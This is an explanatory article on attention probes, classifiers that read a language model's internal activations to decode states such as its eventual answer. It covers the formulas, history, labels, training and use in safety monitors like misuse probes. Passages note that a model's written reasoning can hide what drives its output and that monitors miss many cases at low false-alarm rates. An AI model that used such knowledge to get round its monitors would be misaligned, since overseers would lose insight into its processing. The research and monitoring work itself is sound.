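# Attention probes: decoding a neural network's internal states from its activations across positions and layers

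## Activations, internal states and probes

An attention probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network, usually a language model, to estimate some state of the network's processing, such as the answer it is likely to give. Training adjusts only the probe, not the network. Older probes typically use a single activation or a plain average of many, whereas an attention probe uses the activations at many positions in a text and learns how much weight to give each one.

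People want such readings partly because the text a model writes can leave out what drives its output, and partly because they take little extra computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that their probes flagged risky conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

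A language model answering a multiple-choice question may write several hundred words of reasoning, weighing every option to the end, even if it could have given its final answer much earlier. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using questions from MMLU-Redux, an exam covering 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the easier of the two, their attention probes could often predict the final answer well before a second language model could infer it from the written reasoning.

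### What a run leaves behind

A language model works on tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of D numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of L layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from positions up to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on the current position alone. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there. In the notation of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), with r for the vector at position t and layer ℓ:

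$$\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

This running vector is called the residual stream because, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel shared by the parts of the model, through which a much later layer can read what an early layer wrote.

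Here, an activation is the vector at one position and one layer. If a model has L layers and vectors of D numbers, a run over T tokens produces L × T × D numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a text of 1,000 tokens gives about 131 million numbers. Boppana and colleagues saved the activations at every layer for every token of their models' responses, and those models are far larger than Llama-3.1-8B.

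### Three ways to cut the grid

An activation trajectory is an ordered series of activations from this grid. There are three forms:

- Along positions at one layer. Fix layer 20, say, and follow the activations from the first token of the question to the last token of the reasoning. If the model moves from option C to option B halfway through, this is the series in which to look for the move.
- Along layers at one position. Fix the last token of the question and follow its vector from the bottom of the stack to the top. The text stands still here, and what changes is how far the model has processed it.
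- Over the whole grid, all layers and all positions together.

Researchers tracked networks' internal states across positions before transformers existed. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman followed the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it took in a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Most attention probes use the activations along positions at a single layer. McKenzie and colleagues picked layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Boppana and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and reported the best one. They could decode DeepSeek-R1's final answer only from the second half of its layers.

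Depth matters because layers put information into a form that later steps can use, even though a layer can't add information about the input that the layer below it lacked (the data processing inequality). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a picture of a lion. A hexadecimal dump of the image file can contain more information than the picture, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to run away.

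The inequality applies to a layer as a whole. A single position can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from other positions. New information can also enter as the model generates text. When the model samples a token with some randomness, that token becomes a new input, so an answer that looked likely at token 100 may no longer look likely at token 300.

### Why one position may not be enough

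Attention reads all earlier positions, so the activation at token 400 already contains information from the 399 tokens before it. But Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) make the common argument in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that a single activation holds the context in compressed and filtered form, and that pooling (combining many positions into one) recovers information that no single position keeps.

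While a model writes an ordinary word in the middle of a sentence, it needs whatever information predicts the next word, and the letter B may be irrelevant to that prediction. The model also doesn't have to copy B forward from position to position, because attention can later retrieve it from the position where an earlier step stored it.

Boppana and colleagues found this kind of failure. Linear probes on single tokens predicted the final letter at close to chance accuracy at every layer and position, while attention probes on the same models succeeded. They suggest that the state changes at particular tokens, and that a probe can find these tokens only if it sees the whole sequence. That is plausible, though the comparison alone doesn't locate those tokens.

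Probing a single position can also be sensible. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mostly probed the last token of a prompt, on the grounds that the model has processed everything relevant by then. This approach works better for a short prompt with one question about it than for an arbitrary point in a long chain of reasoning.

### Probes, labels and scores

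*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a general scheme in which an original model f turns an input x into activations f_l(x) at layer l, and a probe g maps those activations to a property z. The simplest g is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the D numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. In the exam example, g takes activations from the reasoning so far and returns four probabilities, one for each letter.

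The label is the value the probe should return for a given case. Here it is the letter the model finally gives. If the model answers B and the correct answer is C, the label is still B, because the probe is meant to decode the model's internal state.

A probe learns its weights from a training set of labelled cases, and researchers score it on a separate test set. Boppana and colleagues, for example, scored their probes on 528 held-out MMLU questions. The separation matters because activations have thousands of entries, and a probe with that many weights can memorize its training cases, which Alain and Bengio warn would make the measurement meaningless.

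The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of test cases that the probe gets right. With four equally common answer letters, random guessing gets 25%. For yes-or-no questions, researchers often prefer three other measures, which a small example can define. Suppose a probe scores five responses for whether the model will answer B. Two of the responses end in B and score 0.9 and 0.4. The other three end in another letter and score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

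AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Here, the B response with 0.9 scores above all three non-B responses, and the B response with 0.4 scores above two of them. That is five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

To act on a score, someone has to pick a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that score above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, one of the three non-B responses does, so the rate is 1/3. The false negative rate is the share of positive cases that the probe misses, which here is one of two, or 1/2. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 lets the probe catch both B responses, and the false positive rate stays at 1/3. Raising it to 0.7 reduces the false positive rate to 0 but leaves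 the false negative rate at 1/2.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so, as Sarfati and colleagues point out, a probe can rank cases well while its probabilities are badly off. A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at the threshold a user needs. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets, but when they allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. Such a probe may be fine for a monitor that passes its alarms on to a more careful check, but it would be a poor basis for cutting users off.

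### Decodable, represented, used

Suppose that, halfway through a model's reasoning, a probe correctly predicts the model's final answer letter in 90% of test cases. Saying that the model "has decided on B" combines three claims, and the probe's score supports some of them much more strongly than others.

A good test score directly establishes the modest claim that the state is decodable, meaning that a probe of this kind, with this training set, can recover the letter from the activations of new cases. Good and bad scores both depend on the probe and the data as well as the model, as Belinkov's notation makes explicit. A linear probe may fail simply because the information isn't available in linear form.

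A stronger claim is that the network represents the state, meaning that its own computation produced something in the activations that stands for the answer itself. A probe can score high even if this claim is false, because it may read something else that correlates with the label. For example, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may really be detecting which word is present, since most words belong mainly to one category. A similar problem arises in the exam because a strong model mostly answers correctly, so the letter it will give is usually the correct one. A probe could then learn to work out the correct option from information about the question in the activations, before the model has settled on an answer. Control tasks, which train the probe on arbitrary labels, help to show how much of a score comes from the probe's own learning.

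The meaning of "represents" is disputed. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a weakest sense, in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information is usable or affects behaviour. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and anything that can be decoded from a model's activations is represented in them almost by definition. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria are much stricter. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases them, an activation pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern could also misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation requirement on the grounds that it does not help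 explain anything.

Under Harding's definition, a network represents something only if it also uses that representation. In experimental work, representation and use are better treated separately because they need different evidence. The network uses a state if its later computation, and ultimately its output, depends on the pattern the probe found. A probe might be able to read B from the model's activations at token 200, but the model might still work out its final answer afresh from the text it has written.

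A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the property being predicted. Belinkov points out that researchers train the model f first, then train the probe g on its activations without further reference to the task f was trained for. He also reports an experiment with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy, in which they trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the models' task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

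Even when a state affects a model's output, the weights of a probe that decodes it may not give the right direction to change. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which sorted a model's failures on medical material into three kinds, trained probes reached 51.2% accuracy. Directions found by contrasting groups of examples reached 51.5%, though they differed from the probes' directions. These accuracies give no reason to prefer either set as a target for intervention. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change activations during a run and see whether the answer changes.

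Researchers don't always keep to these distinctions in published work. For example, Boppana and colleagues call the decoded letter the model's "belief", which is at least a claim about what the model represents.

### Where the method came from

*Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) traces probing to neuroscientists who, from about 2003, trained classifiers on recorded brain activity to predict features of what a subject was seeing or reading. According to Belinkov, perhaps the first comparable studies of language representations came in 2015, when two groups predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe under that name. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points of a system. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the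 probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, with almost no increases along the way.

Learned pooling has a separate origin. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) studied bags of instances in which only the bag as a whole has a label. A typical bag is a microscope slide divided into many patches, where a doctor has marked the slide as malignant without marking individual patches. Earlier methods combined the patches by a fixed rule, such as the mean or the maximum. Ilse and colleagues instead used a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1 and are computed from the patches by a small network. A text with one label and hundreds of activations poses much the same problem, except that tokens are ordered, unlike the instances in a bag.

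A year later, language researchers combined both techniques. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, in which a probe predicts, for instance, the role that "strawberry ice cream" plays in relation to "eat". The probe pooled the vectors within each phrase by learned attention. It had no access to vectors outside the phrases, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come from the vectors within them. One version also mixed the model's layers with learned weights, which raised F1 (a score that balances misses against false alarms) by 1 to 3 points over using the top layer joined to the word vectors.

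The attention probe in its present form began as a baseline in a study of sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of mostly inactive features. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether these features make for better probes. Features pooled over all tokens beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets. They suspected that last-token probes were too weak a comparison, so they built a stronger baseline that pooled activations with a single learned query. When they included that probe, the share of datasets on which the features did best fell to 8.7%.

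McKenzie and colleagues adopted the new baseline a few months later as their main probe for high-stakes conversations. Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose then extended it in a 2025 post for the research group EleutherAI, using several heads, each with its own weighting of the tokens, and a learned bias for position. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put a small neural network in front of this multi-head probe. Their results informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini.

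## How an attention probe computes its reading

A linear probe has one learned vector, and the simplest attention probe has two. The query vector q sets how much weight each token gets, and the value vector v sets what the token contributes. A query vector and its value vector are together called a head.

### One head, worked by hand

Let x_j be the activation at position j of some layer, in a text of n tokens. The probe multiplies the entries of q and x_j pairwise and adds up the products (a dot product), which gives the attention score s_j. A function called the softmax then turns the n scores into positive weights a_j that add up to 1. The output A is the average of the tokens' values v·x_j under these weights:

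$$s_j = q\cdot x_j,\qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{s_k}},\qquad A = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,(v\cdot x_j)$$

To get a probability, the probe adds a learned constant to A and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to the sum, z. Kantamneni and colleagues used this formula in early 2025, and researchers still use it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it too and, as a precaution, trains three copies of the probe from different random starting points and averages their scores.

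In a small example, three tokens have the activations (0, −1), (2, 3) and (0, −1). The query q = (1, 0) picks out the first entry of each, and the value vector v = (0, 1) picks out the second. The scores are therefore 0, 2 and 0, and the values are −1, 3 and −1. The exponentials of the scores are 1, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 9.39, so the weights are 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107. The output is 0.787 × 3 − 2 × 0.107 = 2.15, while the plain mean of the values is 0.33. If the learned constant is zero, the sigmoid turns the output into a probability of 0.90 and the plain mean into 0.58.

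Sarfati and colleagues write the same computation in a different order. They first average the activations, which gives (1.57, 2.15) here, and then apply the value vector. The result is identical as long as the last step is linear. The order matters when a nonlinear classifier follows the pooling, because the classifier receives only the averaged vector.

Only differences between scores affect the weights. Adding 10 to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of each weight by the same factor, so the weights stay the same. The ratio of two weights is e raised to the difference of their scores, so the middle token in the example gets e² ≈ 7.39 times the weight of either neighbour. Doubling the query doubles that difference, which raises the middle token's weight to 0.965 and the output to 2.86.

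With thousands of entries per activation, dot products can easily become large enough for one token to get nearly all the weight. To make this less likely, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReLope*, divide the scores by the square root of the number of entries, D, which is 64 for vectors of 4,096 numbers. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) probed small models trained on generated stories and found that softmax pooling often concentrated on a single token. Plain averaging also did poorly, probably because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens.

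The output is an average, so it cannot leave the range of the values, which is −1 to 3 in the example. This makes the probe bad at counting. A second copy of the middle token raises the output from 2.15 to 2.52, and further copies bring it closer to 3. Duplicating all three activations leaves the output at 2.15. *What Softmax Throws Away* (2026) describes the same weakness in networks that use attention on graphs, where one remedy is to add an unweighted sum or an explicit count. The paper's own remedy is to rescale the output according to how concentrated the weights are.

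### The mean, the maximum and the last token

McKenzie and colleagues compared the attention probe with simpler rules that apply one learned vector θ to every token and then combine the results. The table shows the results of several of these rules for the three-token example, with θ equal to v.

| Rule | How it combines the tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of θ·x_j | 0.33 |
| Maximum | largest θ·x_j | 3 |
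| Last token | θ·x_n | −1 |
| Softmax probe | average of θ·x_j, weighted by the softmax of θ·x_j / 5 | 1.11 |
| Attention probe | average of v·x_j, weighted by the softmax of q·x_j | 2.15 |

When the query is all zeros, every score is 0 and every weight is 1/n, so the attention probe is a mean probe. The EleutherAI code starts training from a zero query, and Zeng and colleagues start close to one. Training then determines how far each probe moves away from the mean.

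The first step away from the mean has a simple form. For a small query,

$$A \;\approx\; \overline{v\cdot x} \;+\; \mathrm{Cov}(q\cdot x,\; v\cdot x)$$

where the first term is the plain mean of the values. The covariance is the average of score times value, minus the product of the average score and the average value. It is positive when tokens with high scores also tend to have high values. With a query one tenth as long, the scores in the example are 0, 0.2 and 0. The approximation gives 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.51, and the exact output is 0.52.

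Another design, the covariance probe, projects each activation onto two small sets of k learned directions, multiplies every projection in one set by every projection in the other, and averages the k × k products over the text. It can therefore detect that two features tend to be high at the same tokens. Mean pooling does not capture this, but attention pooling captures one such number, the covariance between the query's direction and the value's, compared with k² for a covariance probe. Sarfati and colleagues' claim that neither mean nor attention pooling captures this information is thus a little too strong for attention pooling.

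The softmax probe in the table is an attention probe whose query is the value vector divided by 5. As this divisor, called the temperature, goes to zero, the rule becomes the maximum, and as it grows, the rule becomes the mean. Since the same vector determines both weights and values, the tokens with the highest values always get the most weight, and a token with a very low value gets almost none. That is a drawback if the evidence against a label is concentrated in one place. Suppose a single sentence shows that a conversation about poisoning is about the plot of a novel. Unlike a softmax probe, an attention probe with a separate query can give that sentence both a high score and a strongly negative value.

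Learned pooling can also approximate a maximum without having one built in. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Set Transformer*, trained small networks to output the largest number in a set. The networks were off by an average of 2.13 with mean pooling, 0.14 with maximum pooling, and 0.21 when they used attention throughout, including for the pooling.

Shuffling the activations does not change the output of the formula so far. The activations still carry some information about order, because the model processed the tokens in sequence. To let the probe use position directly, the EleutherAI version adds a term w·j to the score of token j, where w is a learned slope. With a zero query and a slope of 5, each token gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of the one before it, so the last token gets 99.3% of the total weight however long the text is. As the slope goes to infinity, the probe becomes a last-token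 probe. A strongly negative slope puts nearly all the weight on the first token.

### Several heads and a small network in front

One softmax produces one set of weights. If the evidence lies in two kinds of places, for example in the sentence that compares the options and in the latest token, a single head has to split its weight between them. A probe with H heads has a query and a value vector for each, computes H separate weighted averages, and adds them up. Kramár and colleagues also pass each activation through a small MLP first, with the same MLP at every position. Together with EleutherAI's position slope, the full formula is:

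$$y_j = \mathrm{MLP}(x_j),\qquad s_{h,j} = q_h\cdot y_j + w_h\, j,\qquad f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j} e^{s_{h,j}}\,(v_h\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{h,j}}}$$

EleutherAI omits the MLP from its probe, and Kramár and colleagues omit the position slope. For a question with four possible answers, each head has one query and four value vectors, one per answer, so all four outputs share the same attention weights.

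Without the MLP, a token's score and value can only rise or fall steadily along some direction of its activation. The MLP processes each token separately, alternating linear maps with a step that sets negative numbers to zero. This lets the probe reserve high scores for tokens where two features are present together, or where one feature is in a middle range.

The EleutherAI researchers measured how widely a head spreads its weights by computing the entropy of the weights, which is zero if one token has all the weight and highest if all tokens have the same weight. They divided this entropy by the highest value possible for a text of that length. The ratio is 0.61 in the three-token example. In their probes, it generally rose with the number of heads and varied a lot between datasets. So extra heads didn't simply specialize in single tokens, although an average over heads could hide a few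 that did.

These probes are small compared with the model. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, and each of its activations is 4,096 numbers wide. At that width, a linear probe has 4,096 weights, a single attention head has 8,192, and eight heads have 65,536, plus eight position slopes if the probe uses them. A probe that chooses among four answer letters has 20,480 weights with one head and 163,840 with eight. Most designs add a constant or two. The MLP can easily have more weights than any of these, since a first layer with 100 units needs 409,600.

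Even a one-head attention probe is nonlinear, because the activations determine the weights as well as the values. The direction in which a small change to an activation would most raise the output therefore varies between tokens and texts, while in a linear probe it is always the same.

### Updating the reading one token at a time

The softmax divides by a sum over all tokens, so every new token changes every weight. It might seem that a probe that runs while a model is writing has to start again at each token. Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't. Let Z be the sum of the exponentials so far and A the current output. A new token arrives with score s_new and value v_new. The sum becomes Z_new = Z + e^(s_new), and the new output is

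$$A_{\text{new}} = \frac{Z\,A + e^{s_{\text{new}}}\,v_{\text{new}}}{Z_{\text{new}}}$$

because Z·A is the old weighted sum before the division. Replacing Z with Z_new − e^(s_new) and rearranging gives

$$A_{\text{new}} = A + b\,(v_{\text{new}} - A),\qquad b = \frac{e^{s_{\text{new}}}}{Z_{\text{new}}}$$

The output moves a fraction b of the way towards the new token's value, where b is the weight that the softmax would give that token.

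In the example, the first token has score 0 and value −1, so Z = 1 and A = −1. The second has score 2 and value 3. Z rises to 8.39, b is 7.39/8.39 = 0.88, and the output moves 88% of the way from −1 to 3, reaching 2.52. The third token has score 0 and value −1. Z rises to 9.39, b is 0.107, and the output falls to 2.15, as before.

The intermediate value, 2.52, is what the probe would return for a text that stopped after two tokens. This holds for most language models, because later tokens don't change the activations of earlier ones.

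If all scores are equal, the newest token's weight b is 1/n, where n is the number of tokens so far, and the update is a running mean. After 999 tokens with equal scores, the next one moves the output by a thousandth of the difference between its value and the current output. To get half the weight, it would need a score 6.9 higher than the others (the natural logarithm of 999). This may help explain why long texts can dilute a short but important passage.

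In practice there is one complication. Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, note that in common number formats the exponential of a score of 89 or more overflows to infinity. When all scores are available at once, the usual fix is to subtract the largest from each of them, but a running computation doesn't know yet which score will be the largest. Kramár and colleagues therefore store ℓ, the logarithm of Z, and update it with m, the larger of ℓ and s_new:

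$$\ell_{\text{new}} = m + \log\left(e^{\ell - m} + e^{s_{\text{new}} - m}\right),\qquad b = e^{\,s_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{new}}}$$

No exponent here is positive. At the third token of the example, ℓ rises from 2.13 to 2.24, and b = e^(−2.24) = 0.107 again.

The idea predates attention probes. *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) showed how to compute the softmax's denominator in a single pass over the data, and Rabe and Staats extended this to the weighted sum in a transformer's attention. Their version stores a running vector because a transformer's values are vectors. In a probe with one output, each value is a single number, so each head needs to store only A and ℓ.

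An eight-head probe thus stores 16 numbers regardless of the text's length, whereas keeping the activations of a 1,000-token text from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 4.1 million numbers. The probe also does the same amount of work for each token, two dot products per head plus the small update, so total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their one-head probe on Llama-3.3-70B uses about 16,000 operations per token, compared with about 140 billion for the model itself.

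### One query instead of one per token

Attention inside a transformer uses the same softmax, but each token supplies a query of its own. In the notation of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, where the rows of X are the activations and Q, K and V are learned matrices, a self-attention unit computes

$$f(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(X Q K^{\top} X^{\top}\right) X V$$

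In self-attention, the matrix inside the softmax has a score for every pair of tokens. A 1,000-token text therefore has a million scores, or about half that in a language model, where tokens can't attend to later ones. A probe head has only 1,000 scores, because it uses the same query for every token and every text. Its weights still differ between texts because the activations differ, but the ratio of two tokens' weights depends only on those two tokens' activations and, if the head has a position slope, on the distance between the tokens.

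Such a head can't detect whether two tokens match. Suppose a text contains two verdicts, each "safe" or "unsafe", and that each verdict has the same activation wherever it occurs. If the verdicts match, the output is the value of that verdict, whatever the attention weights. If they differ, the output is a weighted average of the two values, so it lies between them. Any threshold that puts both matching cases on one side therefore puts the mixed cases there too. An MLP before the head doesn't help, because it only changes what the two values are.

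Two heads are enough to detect whether the verdicts differ. The activation is +1 for "safe" and −1 for "unsafe". The first head has query 5 and value 1, so it gives nearly all its weight to a "safe" verdict if there is one. The second has query −5 and value −1, so it favors an "unsafe" verdict in the same way. When the verdicts match, one head outputs +1 and the other −1, and the sum is 0. When they differ, both heads output almost exactly +1, and the sum is almost exactly 2. In effect, the first head outputs the largest activation and the second outputs the smallest with its sign reversed, so the sum is the distance between those two activations.

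This trick doesn't extend to matching arbitrary items. For example, a probe might need to detect whether any name in the second half of a text already appeared in the first half, when each activation carries only the word at its own position. Under the running update, the probe retains only two numbers per head from the first half. With eight heads, that makes sixteen numbers of limited precision, which can't record which of thousands of names have appeared, so the number of heads would have to grow with the text.

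Another option is to put a nonlinear network after the pooling, which removes the limit in principle. For the two verdicts, the mean activation is +1, −1 or 0, and a small network can learn to treat 0 differently from the other two. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that applying a network to each element, summing the outputs and passing the sum through another network can represent any function of a set that ignores order. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because pooling processes each element separately and discards information about how elements relate. In their experiments, such networks fitted even the training data poorly when they had to find the centres of clusters of points.

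A self-attention layer inside the probe can make comparisons directly because it computes a score for every pair of inputs. Sanford and colleagues prove that a single self-attention unit, with a small network before and after it, can mark every number in a sequence that gives a multiple of M when added to another number in the sequence. A single layer cannot do the same with sums of three numbers unless its number of heads or the size of its vectors grows quickly with the length of the sequence.

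Comparing every pair of tokens takes computation that grows with the square of the length, and the simple running update no longer works. Rabe and Staats reduce the memory that self-attention needs, but not the number of pairs. Lee and colleagues make the computation linear again by routing all comparisons between tokens through a fixed number of learned vectors.

Many probes don't need any of this, because the model has its own self-attention layers. If the model has already compared the two verdicts and written the result into the activation of a later token, a single head can read it there.

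## Choosing the labels and training the probe

Training adjusts the query and value vectors until the probe's outputs match the training labels as closely as possible. The probe learns to predict whatever the labels record, so the meaning of a good score depends on which labels were chosen.

### What the label records

Suppose a user writes that their doctor says antibiotics cure the flu, and asks whether this is right. It isn't, because a virus causes the flu and antibiotics act on bacteria, but the model replies that the doctor is right.

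A researcher could label each prompt by a property of the input, such as whether it is about medicine. This label would be the same for any model. A probe that predicts it well shows that the activations carry information about the topic, but a classifier could get the same information from the words alone. McKenzie and colleagues use a label of this kind, whether a conversation is high-stakes. It is useful for a monitor but reveals little about what the model will do.

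If the label is the truth of the doctor's statement, it is "false". The words alone don't determine this, so the model has to supply some knowledge. But if the model has learned the myth as fact, the label is still "false", and the activations may contain nothing that matches it. When the probe returns "false" while the model agrees with the doctor, there are at least two possible explanations, which the probe's score can't distinguish. The model may have the right information and defer to the doctor anyway, or the probe may have learned to recognize popular myths because many of the false statements in its training set were myths.

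The label can also record what the model goes on to do, which here is to agree. This label can be assigned only after the model replies, and a different model might get a different label for the same prompt. Boppana and colleagues used this kind of label, the model's final answer letter. A good score means that the activations predict the behaviour, but it doesn't show what information the probe relies on. If the model agrees with nearly every doctor, the probe can get this case right by detecting the word "doctor".

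Such labels also differ in real data. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for ideas for prank-calling a friend. WildGuard, a harmful-content classifier, labeled the request harmful, the model's reasoning harmless, and the final response, which suggested posing as a stranded hiker in need of help, harmful. Many people would dispute at least the first of these labels. A probe trained on WildGuard's labels learns to predict them, including the mistaken ones.

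Rules also produce wrong labels. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, wanted to detect answers that a given passage doesn't support. They had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions about short passages and labelled each answer twice, once using a second language model as a judge and once using rules. The first rule accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, so if the reference is "Paris", it accepts "It was not Paris but Lyon". The researchers trained their probes on the judge's labels but stored both and flagged disagreements, so that others can find the doubtful cases. A label can also be a probability instead of a yes or no, which suits borderline cases.

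### Existing text or the model's own output

Labels of behaviour normally require the model to generate a response to every training prompt, and someone or something then has to label the responses. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested whether cheaper data would do. Their probes had to predict, from the prompt and the model's reasoning, whether its final response would be harmful. They compared several kinds of training data:

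- Own outputs: the model's reasoning on each prompt, labelled by whether WildGuard found the final response harmful.
- Raw messages: conversations from existing safety datasets in the model's usual chat format, with the datasets' own labels.
- Template: the same conversations, placed between a warning about potentially harmful content and the unfinished sentence "The above content is".
- Template, response only: a similar template without the user's prompt.

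The table shows the AUROC on the WildGuardMix test set, averaged over seven reasoning models.

| Training data | Last token | Average pooling | Maximum pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own outputs | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |
| Raw messages | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| Template | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Template, response only | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.878 |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that template data is sufficient. With maximum pooling, that holds for the five Llama and Qwen models, which lost between 0.002 and 0.026 compared with using their own outputs. The two Gemma-4 models lost 0.101 and 0.117, though their error bars are wide. With average pooling, no model lost more than 0.04, and one of the Gemma models did slightly better with the template. The template's wording doesn't seem essential, since raw messages did better than the template on average with maximum pooling.

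Last-token probes scored 0.15 lower on average when they were trained on templates. This is probably because the template ends just before the model judges the content, while the model's own reasoning doesn't end at such a point. Pooled probes depend less on any single position. None of the probes in this comparison used learned attention, so it is unclear whether an attention probe would learn to rely on the template's last few words.

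The result should also be interpreted cautiously because the template labels used for training describe text given to the model, while the test labels describe what the model goes on to write. The test set contains both harmful and harmless requests, and harmful requests presumably get more harmful responses. A probe that only detects whether a request is harmful would therefore score well above 0.5. For a label such as the letter the model will choose, existing text can't replace the model's own answers, because the label doesn't exist until the model has answered.

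### Training on partial texts

Boppana and colleagues wanted their probes to decode the model's answer at every point of its reasoning, regardless of the text's length. During training, they cut each text at a random position and gave the probe only the part before the cut, called a prefix. The label was still the letter the model finally answered. They don't report a comparison with probes trained on whole texts.

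One good reason to expect such a difference is that a complete chain of reasoning often ends with a sentence that names the answer. Suppose a probe trained only on complete texts learns to give one token of that sentence an attention score of 8, while the other 400 tokens score 0. The answer token gets 88% of the weight, since e⁸ ≈ 2,981 and 2,981/3,381 ≈ 0.88. A prefix of 200 tokens lacks that token, but the weights must still add up to 1, so each of the 200 tokens gets 0.5%. The output is then a plain average of values that had little influence during training, yet the probe may turn it into a confident probability.

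Prefix training also affects what an early score means. Probes usually train by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Suppose that, among prefixes the probe can't tell apart, 60% come from responses that end in B. If the probe gives B the probability y, its average loss on them is

$$-0.6\log y - 0.4\log(1-y)$$

This is lowest at y = 0.6. So a score of 0.6 is a forecast that the model will answer B in about 60% of similar cases, not a sign that it is 60% committed to B. The model might already have settled on an answer in each of these cases, in a form the probe can't read.

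### Storing the activations

Salehmohamed and colleagues saved LLaMA-2-7B's activations at all 32 layers for up to 96 tokens of each answer. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

$$32 \times 96 \times 4{,}096 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 25\ \text{MB}$$

At that size, 15,000 answers take about 377 GB. Keeping one layer would reduce this to about 12 GB, and keeping only each answer's average activation at that layer would reduce it to 123 MB. But an attention probe can't train on these averages, because its query has to score individual tokens.

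Long texts need much more storage. One layer of a million-token prompt takes about 8 GB at the same width, so one layer of 50 such prompts would take more space than all layers of the 15,000 short answers. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, tried adding prompts of this length to the training set. The activations no longer fit in accelerator memory, so the researchers had to move data in and out throughout training, and the cost rose 22-fold.

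For probes on a single layer, they recommend saving the activations to disk once, which makes it quick to try new designs. They contrast this with Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues, who trained probes on many layers and recommended recomputing the activations during training. Both recommendations make sense, since saving more layers takes more storage, while the model has to run through the text in either case.

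### Fitting the weights

EleutherAI published a complete recipe for its attention probes:

1. Set the queries to zero and the value vectors to random numbers.
2. Put 80% of the cases in the training set and 20% in the test set.
3. Try four strengths of weight decay (0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1), using five-fold cross-validation on the training set.
4. Train for 500 steps with AdamW, a standard optimizer for neural networks.
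5. Score the probe on the test set.

The queries start at zero, so the probe begins as a mean probe. In a text where the output should rise, the first training steps tend to raise the scores of tokens with above-average values. With several heads, the value vectors need to start random because heads with identical queries and values would receive the same updates and remain copies of each other.

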